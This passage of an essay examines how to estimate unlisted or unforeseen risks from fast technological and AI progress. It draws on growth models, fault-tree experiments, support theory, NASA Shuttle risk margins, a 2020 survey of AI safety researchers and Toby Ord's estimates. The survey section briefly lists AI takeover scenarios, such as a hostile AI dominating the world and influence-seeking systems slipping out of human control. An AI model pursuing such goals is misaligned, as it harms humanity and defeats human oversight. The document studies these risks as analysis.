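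Faster technological progress can also bring dangers sooner without speeding up the response to them. Suppose a new weapon takes twenty years to become cheap and a treaty takes five years to agree. The treaty is then in place fifteen years before the weapon is cheap. If technology develops ten times faster and the treaty still takes five years, the weapon becomes cheap after two years, three years before the treaty is in place.

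Open problems can also make one another worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that merging all advanced AI development into one project might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but would concentrate power. Five open problems form 10 pairs that might conflict like this, and 50 form 1,225. Most pairs would be harmless, but the fast decade has about twelve times as many opportunities for conflict, even after allowing for the shorter period.

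### The urn and the growth models

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. People can't put a ball back. If black balls are fatal whatever anyone does, drawing faster only brings the disaster forward. But if they are fatal only by default, a civilisation that became much better at controlling dangerous technology before it drew one might survive, and the pace of drawing would then matter a great deal.

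In the urn, danger comes from drawing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that waiting is dangerous too. A world that already has nuclear weapons runs some risk every year it stays as it is. They call this state risk, because it depends on the current state of technology, and in their first model it is the only risk. They write the yearly risk at technology level A as δ(A), so that

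cumulative risk = ∫ δ(A) / (speed at which technology passes A) dA

and the chance of surviving for ever is e^(−cumulative risk). Moving faster means spending less time at each dangerous level. A stage with a yearly risk of 0.1% has about a 9.5% chance of ending in catastrophe if it lasts a century, and a 1% chance if it lasts a decade. Stopping for good is fatal, since any fixed yearly risk eventually catches up with a civilisation that never leaves it behind. Acceleration therefore either lowers the total risk or, if no later technology is ever safe enough, makes no difference to a catastrophe that was coming anyway.

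This doesn't show that later technology will be safe. The two economists base their argument for that on rising wealth. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption is worth less to them and staying alive is worth more, so they give up more consumption for safety. *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020) had already found that this could make risk follow an upside-down U, rising while a society learned to make dangerous things and falling once it could afford protection. Aschenbrenner added that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grew quickly with the size of the economy and research gave rapidly diminishing returns.

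Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider transition risk, the risk from developing new technology rather than from living with it. If every experiment has its own fixed risk, acceleration leaves the total unchanged, as in the example of the 100 developments. But in a passage from the newest version of their paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they say that faster growth raises transition risk if the yearly risk grows more than in proportion to the number of experiments. The safest growth rate may then be finite, they say, but it is still above zero.

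A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose state risk is 0.1% a year until a century's worth of technology is complete, after which the world is safe. Transition risk is 0.01% a year at the normal pace and rises with the square of the pace. The approximate totals, in percentage points, are:

| Pace | Years taken | State risk | Transition risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
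| Three times faster | 33 | 3.3 | 3 | 6.3 |
| Ten times faster | 10 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

On these numbers, a century of progress is as dangerous in a decade as in a century, and the safest pace is about three times the normal one. If transition risk were lower, the safest pace would be higher. In the revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". But nobody has seen progress at ten times the normal pace, so nobody has measured how steeply transition risk rises at that pace.

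Their results also assume that safety can speed up along with everything else. They show what happens when it can't, using a mathematical version of the pacing problem. The yearly risk at time t is A × x, where A is the level of technology and x = (1 + t)^(−2) represents the effect of protective policies and tools that improve on their own schedule. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−2), about 14%. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5 while x follows the same path, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

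Much of the disagreement between the two papers is about that assumption. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's more optimistic model, a planner picks the best safety policy at every moment and never has a backlog. MacAskill and Moorhouse are worried about governments slowed by procedure, such as having to give notice of meetings. The growth models are a good reason to welcome acceleration if AI makes governments faster as well as richer, but they are much less reassuring if it only makes them richer.

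Greater wealth may not lead to more safety. In a 2019 discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous technology however much they consume. Military competition is hard to fit into a model with one planner. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) presents a case with no safety response, in which AI runs the world without reducing existential risks and faster growth raises the yearly risk of extinction. If people are fairly averse to risk, a planner in that model will accept very little extinction risk in exchange for growth, however fast.

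Trammell and Aschenbrenner measure the risk that a catastrophe ever happens. Someone who mainly cares about the next thirty years could accept all their mathematics and still want to slow down, because acceleration can move the most dangerous period into those years.

### Leaving later problems to aligned AI

If AI will soon be much better than people at solving problems, preparing now may be a waste of effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this in some cases. They see limited value in searching by hand for drugs that AI may soon find much faster, or in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late in the process. They recommend early work when at least one of these conditions holds:

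- The problem will arrive before AI can help with it.
- The opportunity to solve it will close before then.
- Early work will make AI's help available sooner, to more people or in a better form.

Seizures of power meet the first condition. A group could take over a country with moderately capable AI and then control the more capable systems that followed, so nobody else could use those systems to undo the takeover. International bargains often meet the second. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of getting everything, and so agree in advance to share. Once one of them has won, it no longer has a reason to sign. Treaties also take years to negotiate, and even superintelligent help may not speed this up much.

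These are good answers for named challenges, but the first two conditions are hard to apply to unknown unknowns, because nobody can check when an unimagined problem will arrive or whether the opportunity to deal with it is closing. The developments hardest to imagine may also come early, as fission does in the second year of the compressed 1925. It is therefore risky to assume that they are mostly far off and can be left to later AI, as with nanotechnology.

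That leaves the third condition, which is also MacAskill and Moorhouse's main hope for dealing with problems nobody has thought of. They want AI tools that check arguments and make forecasts, and officials who are able to use them. When they wrote, British and American civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best publicly available models. They also suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers, because a series of modest advances might never seem alarming enough to act on.

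Amodei's hope that AI will anticipate new problems depends on preparations like these. A correct warning will not help if the people in charge are not allowed to use the AI that produced it, or if they prefer advisers who agree with them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the biggest danger from radical new truths may be that society fails to take them seriously. More intelligent AI would not solve this by itself, and trust in its advice could take years to build.

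MacAskill and Moorhouse also make a riskier suggestion, that starting the intelligence explosion earlier could spread it over more time and make the fastest years less extreme, because AI developers would already have used up some of the possible software improvements. But nobody knows how close AI is to improving itself at an accelerating rate, so starting early could set off the rapid change it was supposed to soften, before governments had made any of the other preparations.

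### Unknown benefits

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has criticised arguments that treat the mere possibility of some unforeseen harm as a reason against a technology. An unforeseen benefit is just as possible, so unless someone can say more about either, these possibilities give no reason to go faster or slower.

This is a sound objection to slowing AI down only because something unknown might go wrong, but a much weaker objection to preparing. Suppose an unforeseen development is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, so its expected value is zero. Preparation that raises the good result to +12 and limits the bad one to −4 would raise the expected value to +4. Better forecasts and quicker institutions could do both, since they help people adopt an unexpected cure as well as contain an unexpected weapon. MacAskill and Moorhouse list abundance among their challenges for a similar reason,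 because people can mishandle good developments too.

A case for slowing down needs some known difference between the harms and the benefits. One candidate is that a delayed benefit usually still arrives, at least for the people alive by then, while extinction is permanent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work shows that this is not decisive, because the delayed invention might have prevented an extinction, in which case the harm from delay is also irreversible. The stronger reason is response time. People can know that institutions will fall behind even if they can't name any of the problems that will arrive.

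## How people and engineers misjudge causes missing from a list

To decide how much to spend preparing for problems they can't name, people need a rough estimate of how much of the danger is missing from their lists. Psychologists have studied how well people make such estimates, using a much simpler problem than AI.

### The car that won't start

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people why a car might fail to start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. Engineers use these trees to assess hazards with little history, such as nuclear power at the time. The full tree for the car had six named branches, including the battery and the fuel system, with more specific causes under each. A seventh branch covered "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 delayed trips each branch caused, and their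 answers had to total 100.

Two more groups of students saw shorter trees, each with three of the named branches missing. The instructions warned them that the remaining categories probably didn't cover every possibility. Causes from the missing branches now belonged under "all other problems", so the share assigned to that category should have grown by the combined share of the three missing branches.

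It gained much less. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average answers, including those of professional mechanics who did the same task:

| Who saw the short tree | Missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | What "other" should have been on the short tree | What people answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
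| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The full-tree figures come from 93 other students and 13 other mechanics. In the first row, the missing branches accounted for 39% of failures on the full tree, but the share for "all other problems" rose by only 6.2 percentage points. The students gave about five sixths of the missing probability to causes they could still see. The share for battery trouble, for example, rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

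The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them "almost as insensitive" as lay people, which seems harsh, because the mechanics moved 41% of the missing probability to "all other problems", while students with the same short tree moved 16%. These groups were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, although they still didn't adjust fully.

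In a second study, people who saw a short tree also thought that starting failures of all kinds were less likely. An incomplete list can therefore distort people's estimate of the total as well as how they divide it. The analyst in the first section's example avoided this problem because the 12% estimate of total risk didn't depend on any list. Someone who judges the total from a list may think the risk is lower when the list is shorter.

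The experiment's figures for what "other" should have been come from other people's guesses rather than from repair records. They show that the answers depended on what was on the page, but not which answers were more accurate. The full tree may have led people to exaggerate rare causes such as mischief.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) found results that favoured availability as the explanation for the students' answers. Availability is the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Ambiguous categories added to the effect. For instance, someone who thinks of a broken starter motor might count it as battery trouble if the tree has no better place for it. They also tested whether the students had reasonably inferred that any cause left out by an expert must be rare. They varied how credible the cover story was and found no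 support for this explanation.

This suggests that disclaimers may not help much. Chin's statement that a list of six AI risks is not exhaustive is honest, but like the warning the students received, it doesn't bring any of the missing risks to mind.

### Unpacking a category

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. Each description A has some support, s(A), which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A rather than B is true is then

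P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Unpacking A means replacing it with a list of its parts. If A consists of A₁ and A₂, with no overlap,

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

The parts can have more support than the whole because naming them reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, or makes those possibilities more vivid. Unpacking A therefore tends to raise A's judged probability, and unpacking B tends to lower A's.

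The car experiment gives a rough illustration if the students' percentages on the full tree are treated as measures of support. Battery, fuel and engine, which remain on the short tree, together have 53.3, and "all other problems" has 7.8. If the three missing branches add nothing to "all other problems" when hidden inside it, its share on the short tree should be 7.8 / (7.8 + 53.3), or 12.8%. The students answered 14.0%, almost as if those three kinds of failure no longer existed. For mechanics, the same calculation gives 9.7%, but they answered 21.5%, so they must have allowed for some of the missing causes.

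The effect also works in reverse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the named risks on a list of AI dangers have a total support of 8 and "anything else" has 2. The catch-all gets 2/10, or 20%. Now someone unpacks it:

| Description | Support |
|---|---|
| Dependence on chatbots | 1.5 |
| Loss of purpose | 1 |
| Badly enhanced people | 1 |
| Anything else | 1 |
| Total | 4.5 |

The category now gets 4.5 / (4.5 + 8), or 36%, even though nobody has discovered anything new and the unpacked version covers the same harms.

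Amodei's essay partly unpacks its fifth category this way, by giving examples. A reader who becomes more worried after imagining an AI-made religion might be correcting an earlier oversight or just reacting to a good story. Support theory gives no way to tell which. Slovic and colleagues warn that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem riskier, regardless of the evidence. They cite researchers working on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The researchers raised the remote possibility of contamination by newly created organisms, and soon regretted it when public debate moved on to increasingly frightening scenarios.

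Unpacking can also inflate a total made by adding up separate estimates. According to *Support Theory*, people's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%, but their probabilities for three or more separate possibilities tend to add up to more. An analyst might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% when asked about it as a whole, then give 10% to each of four routes to it, for a total of 40%. A sum of named risks leaves out the unlisted ones but can also exaggerate the named ones, and nobody knows whether the two errors cancel.

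Tversky and Koehler found that this effect is stronger when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies. The students in the car study were judging frequencies, since they had to imagine 100 delayed trips. People have no natural way to imagine 100 first encounters with powerful AI, so their estimates of AI risk may be more sensitive to wording than the students' estimates were.

### The pull towards equal shares

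The judgments described so far mostly made the catch-all too small, but another bias can make it too large. Someone who knows nothing about K possibilities might reasonably give each a probability of 1/K. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* cites evidence that people generally lean towards these equal probabilities. K depends on how somebody divided up the possibilities, so people's answers do too. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen examined this effect, called partition dependence, in 2005.

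Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model a judgment as a mixture of the support for an event and an equal share. In a simplified form,

judged probability = (1 − w) × support + w × (1/K),

where the supports add up to 1 and w measures how strongly equal shares attract the answer. Suppose w is 0.4 and an expert's evidence really supports giving a catch-all 5%. (These numbers are invented too.) The answer then depends heavily on the length of the list:

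| Categories on the list, including the catch-all | Equal share | Judged probability of the catch-all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 23% |
| 5 | 20% | 11% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 20 | 5% | 5% |

On a short list, a catch-all can look substantial just because it has its own row. Splitting a named category in two has the opposite effect, because people give each half an equal share and leave less for everything else. Fischhoff and colleagues found something similar with the car, where a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two. The "other" option in a 2020 survey of AI researchers is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many alternatives were listed with it.

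Which bias has the larger effect depends on the case. In the car experiment, an equal share for "all other problems" would have been about 14% with seven branches and 25% with four. The students' answers were below the equal share on every tree, so the pull towards it should have raised them. "Other" still ended up far too small relative to the full tree, so forgetting the missing causes mattered more. The pull could matter more for a catch-all that people believe is nearly empty.

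Partition dependence also affects the standard used in the car experiment. The full tree listed the three missing branches separately, which pulled each estimate up toward an equal share, so their combined 39% may have been too high. That would make the students' error smaller than it looks, though it seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found the same dependence when untrained people gave lower and upper probabilities instead of a single number, even though a person who knows little can give a wide range.

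Clemen and Ulu suggest reducing the bias by using differences between judgments. Their method is for continuous quantities, but categories can illustrate the idea. Suppose an analyst's evidence gives nuclear war 10% of the total and unlisted causes 5%, and w is again 0.4. Asked whether a catastrophe would come from nuclear war or from something else, the analyst has two options and answers 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 50%, or 26%. Asked about "nuclear war or an unlisted cause", the analyst answers 29%. Both answers include the same 20 points from the 50% term, so subtracting one from the other removes the bias and leaves 3 points. The differences for all the categories, found the same way, would add up to 60 points, and 3/60 is the original 5%.

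This removes the tendency to assign equal shares, but it can't remind the analyst of forgotten causes, because the words "an unlisted cause" still bring very little to mind.

### What the Space Shuttle analysts missed

In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett compare the calculated risks of spacecraft and nuclear reactors with later evidence. The calculations use probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts list the ways an accident could happen, estimate the probability of each and add them up. Benjamin and colleagues say the method is good at finding combinations of component failures, but usually poor at finding accidents in which parts of a system interact in ways nobody designed.

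They illustrate this with the US Space Shuttle, which flew from 1981 to 2011. Different analyses over the years gave very different probabilities of losing the crew on a flight:

| Analysis | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 1982, engineering judgment | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983, greater use of data | About 1 in 35 |
| 1995, limited assessment of selected systems | 1 in 131 |
| 1998, similar to 1995 | 1 in 234 |
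| 2003 to 2010, full assessments | Between 1 in 61 and 1 in 90 |
| 2011, looking back at the first flight | 1 in 12 |

The last figure is at least 80 times the estimate from 1982. It isn't directly comparable with the figures from the 1990s, because by then NASA had redesigned parts of the Shuttle after the loss of *Challenger* in 1986. According to the retrospective analysis, that redesign cut the risk by about 40%. But a federal directive to stop using Freon when applying foam to the external fuel tank unexpectedly led to more debris hitting the Shuttle, and raised the risk of losing the crew by about 80%.

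For a fairer comparison, Benjamin and colleagues ran two versions of the same modern model. One included everything engineers had learned from the *Challenger* accident and the loss of *Columbia* in 2003. The other left out those lessons by using much lower probabilities for debris strikes and for catastrophic failure of the solid rocket motors. Just before the 25th flight, *Challenger*'s last, the full risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found at the time. Before the 87th flight, the ratio was about three.

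These ratios are useful, but they compare one calculation with another, not with a count. The lower figure depends on one analyst's reconstruction of what people would have believed without the accidents. The analyst also assumes that a detailed assessment would have been done well, but the 1982 estimate shows how bad a less careful one could be.

A good flight record probably made the problem worse. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was only about 12% if each flight had a 1-in-12 chance of disaster, but about 98% if each had a 1-in-1,000 chance. So each safe return was some evidence for the lower estimate, even though that estimate was wrong. Benjamin and colleagues list overconfidence from earlier successes among the reasons people underestimated both dangers.

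Benjamin and colleagues call the risks behind both fatal Shuttle accidents underappreciated rather than unknown, because engineers knew before *Challenger* that the rubber O-rings in the rocket joints could fail in the cold, and before *Columbia* that foam from the tank could damage the spacecraft. The 1983 analysis had also put the risk at about 1 in 35, which was still too low but far closer than the estimate made a year earlier. This evidence makes it hard to accept fully what the Shuttle programme manager John Shannon said of the real risk in an interview quoted on collectSPACE, that "there was no way to know at the time".

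A bigger catch-all allowance for unknown unknowns would have made the total risk estimate more accurate, but it would not have fixed the O-rings. Fixing them required someone to raise the estimate for an item already on the list.

### A margin above the calculated risk

NASA projects routinely carry reserves for cost, schedule and mass, because early plans are usually too optimistic. In 2013, the James Webb Space Telescope was expected to cost 3.6 times its original estimate, after adjusting for inflation. NASA's safety policies encouraged risk calculations but traditionally required no comparable reserve. In 2014, NASA's outside safety panel told Congress that "a healthy margin should be maintained" between the calculated risk and the acceptable limit. NASA's system safety handbook also calls for such a margin.

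In its simplest form, the rule is

calculated risk × K ≤ maximum acceptable risk,

where K here is the ratio of all risks to the known ones. If NASA accepts at most a 1-in-200 chance of losing a crew and K is 4, the calculated risk can be no more than 1 in 800. (The figures are illustrative.) A vehicle with a calculated risk of 1 in 400 would then need more work, although nobody could say what the remaining danger was. This is a good answer to the objection that an unspecified risk can't guide action. It can, if there is a calculated number to add it to and a limit that the total must not exceed.

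An ordinary uncertainty range would not replace a catch-all category, because it normally reflects doubt about a model's inputs, not about accidents missing from the model. People also make their ranges too narrow. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give ranges they are 98% sure of, the true value falls outside them 20% to 50% of the time.

To estimate K, Benjamin and colleagues used several kinds of record in a shorter version of their paper, presented in 2014:

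| System | All early risks ÷ known early risks | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Molniya and Soyuz rockets | About 10 | Launch failures |
| Atlas rocket | About 3 | Launch failures |
| Delta rocket | About 1 | Launch failures |
| Space Shuttle, before flight 25 | About 5 | Two versions of one risk model |
| Nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 | Core meltdowns compared with a 1975 forecast |

The rocket figures are less certain than they look because nobody carried out a probabilistic assessment for most of these programmes, so the division between known and unknown risks comes from the pattern of failures. A simpler comparison covers 19 launch systems, in which about 28% of early launches failed, against 7% over the long term. But part of that difference comes from better manufacturing and work on dangers that engineers already understood.

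The reactor figure depends on very few events. The 1975 study predicted one core meltdown in 20,000 years of reactor operation, while the world had three in about 15,000, four times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been right, the chance of three or more in that time would have been about 4%, so luck is a poor explanation. But the study was about American reactors, and Chernobyl and Fukushima were not American, so some of the gap may come from applying the forecast to other reactors.

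### From launch vehicles to AI

The results about memory and wording should carry over to AI fairly well, since they concern the people who read and write lists, but the values of K should not. When a technology has a long enough record, analysts can sometimes estimate its risk without listing causes. Slovic and colleagues note that about 1 in 300 new dams fails when the reservoir is first filled. That figure includes failures from causes nobody thought of, because it counts failed dams rather than reasons for failure. No such count exists for a first decade of extremely fast technological progress.

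Multiplying the known risks by K also works badly when lists differ in quality. Suppose K is 4 and an analyst calculates a known risk of 2%, for a total of 8%. If a careless analyst overlooks half of that risk, the total falls to 4%. The allowance for forgotten dangers shrinks from 6 percentage points to 3, even though the second analyst forgot more of them. NASA can limit this problem by demanding detailed assessments, but published lists of AI risks vary widely in how much they cover.

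Rockets also improve because engineers get to try again. Benjamin and colleagues found that the total risk of losing a vehicle typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers fixed each new problem after it appeared. AI companies can learn similarly from the failures of individual models, provided those failures are small enough to survive and someone notices them, but a society may go through an intelligence explosion only once.

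Indirect effects are especially hard to notice. A lost spacecraft is obvious within minutes, but Slovic and colleagues list several harms that experts missed because they lay outside the system being studied or built up slowly. Farmers widely used the pesticide DDT before scientists had considered its side effects. People had long recognized mining accidents as a harm of coal power, but were slow to discover what acid rain did to ecosystems. Dams and levees made floods rarer, which encouraged so much building on flood plains that average yearly losses went up. An engineer could have listed every way a levee might break and still missed this problem, because working levees encouraged the building.

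The differences between the rockets may be more useful for AI than the average of their ratios. The Soviet Union developed Soyuz under extreme time pressure, and its ratio was about 10. Atlas was under less pressure and had a ratio of about 3. Delta had a ratio of about 1, and it reused much of an earlier rocket, Thor, whose early failures had already exposed most of the surprises. Three rockets are too few to separate the effects of haste and novelty, but both are plausible reasons for a larger allowance for surprises. On that reasoning, a minor update to a familiar AI model needs a smaller allowance than a much more capable system released in a hurry.

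## Two attempts to put a probability on "other" risks

NASA could compare its calculations with actual accidents, but two sets of estimates from 2020 included a probability for a catch-all category with no such record to check it against. One set came from a survey of AI researchers about catastrophes caused by AI. The other was Toby Ord's table in *The Precipice*, which covers every threat to humanity's long-term potential.

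### A survey of AI safety researchers

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent an online survey to 135 researchers working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The survey asked them to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and to say how likely each of these scenarios was to be the one that occurred:

- One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
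- Many AI systems accidentally learn to seek influence, and people lose all control of the future when those systems fail.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence.
- Developments in AI lead to a catastrophic war between humans.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

A sixth option covered "other scenarios", and it got the highest average on both measures:

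| | Each of the five named scenarios | "Other scenarios" |
|---|---|---|
| Median answer | 10% to 12.5% | 20% |
| Mean answer | 15% to 18% | 25% |

Respondents had to assume an AI catastrophe when they gave these shares. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post with figures from the unpublished full paper, the median respondent put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 10%. A fifth of that is 2 percentage points, though multiplying two medians gives only a rough idea of what a typical respondent believed.

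Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind. Most of these scenarios had no public write-up, and the rest had received less attention than the five on the list. The 20% is therefore better evidence that researchers had worries they hadn't published than that a fifth of the danger was something no one had imagined.

Published lists were also changing quickly. Apart from the hostile superintelligence, almost all the scenarios under discussion had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. A similar survey in 2015 might have left most of the remaining four under "other".

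The category was broader still because the survey counted any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Taken literally, this includes a nuclear war that a well-behaved AI would have prevented if anyone had built it. Such a war fits none of the five scenarios. The survey's designers said they had meant to include cases like this but doubted that most respondents had thought of them.

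The definition also covered a future in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. Some of Amodei's indirect effects could qualify, such as a society giving up its freedom to machines that tell people what to do. But most of the harms he describes would be neither permanent nor nearly that large, so the survey doesn't give a probability for his fifth category.

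### Six options and an equal split

Someone with no idea which scenario was most likely might give each of the six options 16.7%. The means for the named scenarios were all within two percentage points of that, so it looks as though the researchers were guessing.

Individual respondents, however, gave the scenarios very different probabilities. Almost all (96%) gave at least one scenario 10% or less, and 64% did so for at least three. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. The averages were similar because respondents disagreed about which scenarios were likely, and their disagreements roughly cancelled out.

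They weren't very sure of their answers either. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0, for answers picked at random, to 6, for the certainty people have about a fair die.

The means also suggest that not everyone's answers added up to 100%. If they had, the six means would add up to 100% too. The means for the five named scenarios ranged from 15% to 18%, so adding 25% for "other" gives a total of at least 103% (four at 15% and one at 18%) and at most 112% (four at 18% and one at 15%). Rounding could just about explain a total of 103%. Another possible explanation is that the means come from different groups of respondents, because the survey asked people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. The scenarios may also have overlapped, which the designers listed as a limitation.

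This doesn't change the result much. Scaling the means to total 100% leaves "other" with 22% to 24%, still more than any named scenario.

The way the survey divided the named risks matters more. The first three scenarios all involve AI systems pursuing goals that people don't share, and the median respondent gave them a combined 50%. "Other" came first largely because the survey split this one kind of danger into three rows. If the three had shared one row, "other" would probably have come a distant second, although partition dependence means that people might have answered a shorter list differently.

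"A fifth to a quarter" is therefore a more useful result than "the most likely scenario", though even the fraction needs caution. The designers said they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again. The respondents were also one group of researchers already worried about AI, and they answered in 2020, two years before ChatGPT.

### Ord's rows for "unforeseen" and "other"

Ord's table gives his personal estimates of the chance that each risk causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. These are the larger entries:

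| Risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks of human origin | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks of human origin | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war, climate change and other damage to the environment | 1 in 1,000 each |
| All risks | 1 in 6 |

All the rows, including the small ones for natural risks, add up to 19%. Treating the risks as independent gives about 18%, which is close to 1 in 6. The unforeseen row makes up between a sixth and a fifth of the total, and the two leftover rows together more than a quarter.

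Ord limits both rows to risks of human origin because he thinks there is a good argument that unknown natural risks are small. He discussed it in *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural events had a 1% chance of wiping them out each century, the chance of lasting this long would be 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. Ord concludes that natural risk is probably below 1 in 2,000 per century. This estimate includes undiscovered natural dangers, since they too could have wiped humans out during those 2,000 centuries.

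There is no such record for technologies that don't exist yet. Ord's main evidence for the unforeseen row is that people found many of the known dangers only in the last hundred years, and he sees no particular sign that new ones are running out. He doesn't put the figure higher because he expects people to take protection more seriously by the time new dangers arrive. The same expectation lowers his total, which he told Wiblin and colleagues would be about 1 in 3 if humanity carried on mostly ignoring these risks.

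New dangers keep appearing, but the record of past discoveries doesn't show how deadly the next ones will be. Ten more dangers as bad as Ord thinks nuclear war is would add about 1% to the total risk, while one more as bad as he thinks AI is would add 10%. His estimate of 3.3% lies between these, and the record doesn't show whether it should be higher or lower.

Recently discovered dangers may also look worse than they are because people don't understand them well. In an average century, the chance that an asteroid more than ten kilometres across hits the Earth is about 1 in 1.5 million. Astronomers now believe they have found all four that come near the Earth, and none is on course to hit it in the next hundred years, so Ord puts the chance for this century at most at a hundredth of that. If estimates for AI and engineered pandemics also fall as people learn more, today's estimates are a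 poor guide to how bad an undiscovered danger would be. But learning more isn't always reassuring. Ord began his book expecting to show that climate change posed little existential risk, and found this harder than he had thought.

Another objection is that a 1-in-30 chance of total catastrophe should come with many smaller disasters, such as ones that kill a tenth of humanity, and history contains very few. This objection has some force against risk estimates for technologies that people have used for a long time. It is much weaker against the estimate in the unforeseen row, because a technology that nobody has invented can't have caused smaller disasters already.

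### How much the numbers could move

Ord says that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. For unforeseen risks, that means a probability between 1 in 90 and 1 in 10. If his other estimates stay the same, unforeseen risks could make up anywhere from 7% to 39% of the total. Even so, Michael Aird thought a factor of three was surprisingly precise for such a subject, as he wrote in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*.

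A comparison with earlier work supports Aird. In 2015, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong put the chance of an existential catastrophe from "unknown consequences" over a century at 0.1%, about a thirty-third of Ord's figure. But they agree with Ord that unknown risks rank near the top. Their figure was ten times their estimate for nanotechnology or synthetic biology, and only AI, which they put at 0% to 10%, could be higher.

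The row for "other" risks has a similar problem, even though Ord could name everything in it. Aird was surprised that Ord's estimate for this row was 20 times his estimate for nuclear war. The row's 2% covers five risks, so they average 0.4% each, which is still four times the figure for nuclear war. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford put the chance of extinction from just one of the five, nanotechnology, at about 5.5%, more than twice what Ord later gave all five. The two figures cover slightly different periods and outcomes, but that is unlikely to explain the difference, so people can disagree about the size of a risk even when it has a name.

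In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord reassessed four of his named risks. He thought climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed. He gave no new numbers, because none of the old ones had moved far, and he didn't reassess his estimate for unforeseen risks. In June 2025, the podcast page *Existential risk and the future of humanity* still gave his total as roughly one in six.

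Some of what he said in 2024 still applies to unforeseen risks. He warned that AI could speed up biology and so create new risks faster, leaving less time to anticipate them. He was also disappointed by how little Britain and the United States had spent after Covid on preparing for future pandemics. Both points weaken his reason for keeping his estimate for unforeseen risks low, which was that protection would improve before the new dangers arrived. But he also described encouraging changes. Scientists produced several Covid vaccines within a year, when experts had expected it to take at least a couple of years, and governments had begun to take existential risk from AI seriously.

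### Whether to give a number at all

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on estimates like these. A forecaster can defend a probability with records of similar events, as a car insurer does, or with a well-tested theory, as astronomers can for asteroids. Narayanan and Kapoor think neither is available for human extinction caused by AI. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that projecting forward from the number of people AI has killed so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but only for current AI, which isn't what people are worried about.

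That leaves personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor show that a good track record isn't enough reason to trust someone's estimates of very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives an answer below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two give different answers for only one event in a hundred, and those answers differ by less than a percentage point. Showing reliably that the forecaster without the 1% minimum is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record while estimating every one-in-a-million risk at one in a hundred.

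Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about AI applies even more strongly to unforeseen risks. They point out that no model can estimate the chance that the model itself is wrong. A figure for unforeseen risks is an estimate of this kind, because it gives the chance that the list of risks omits something important.

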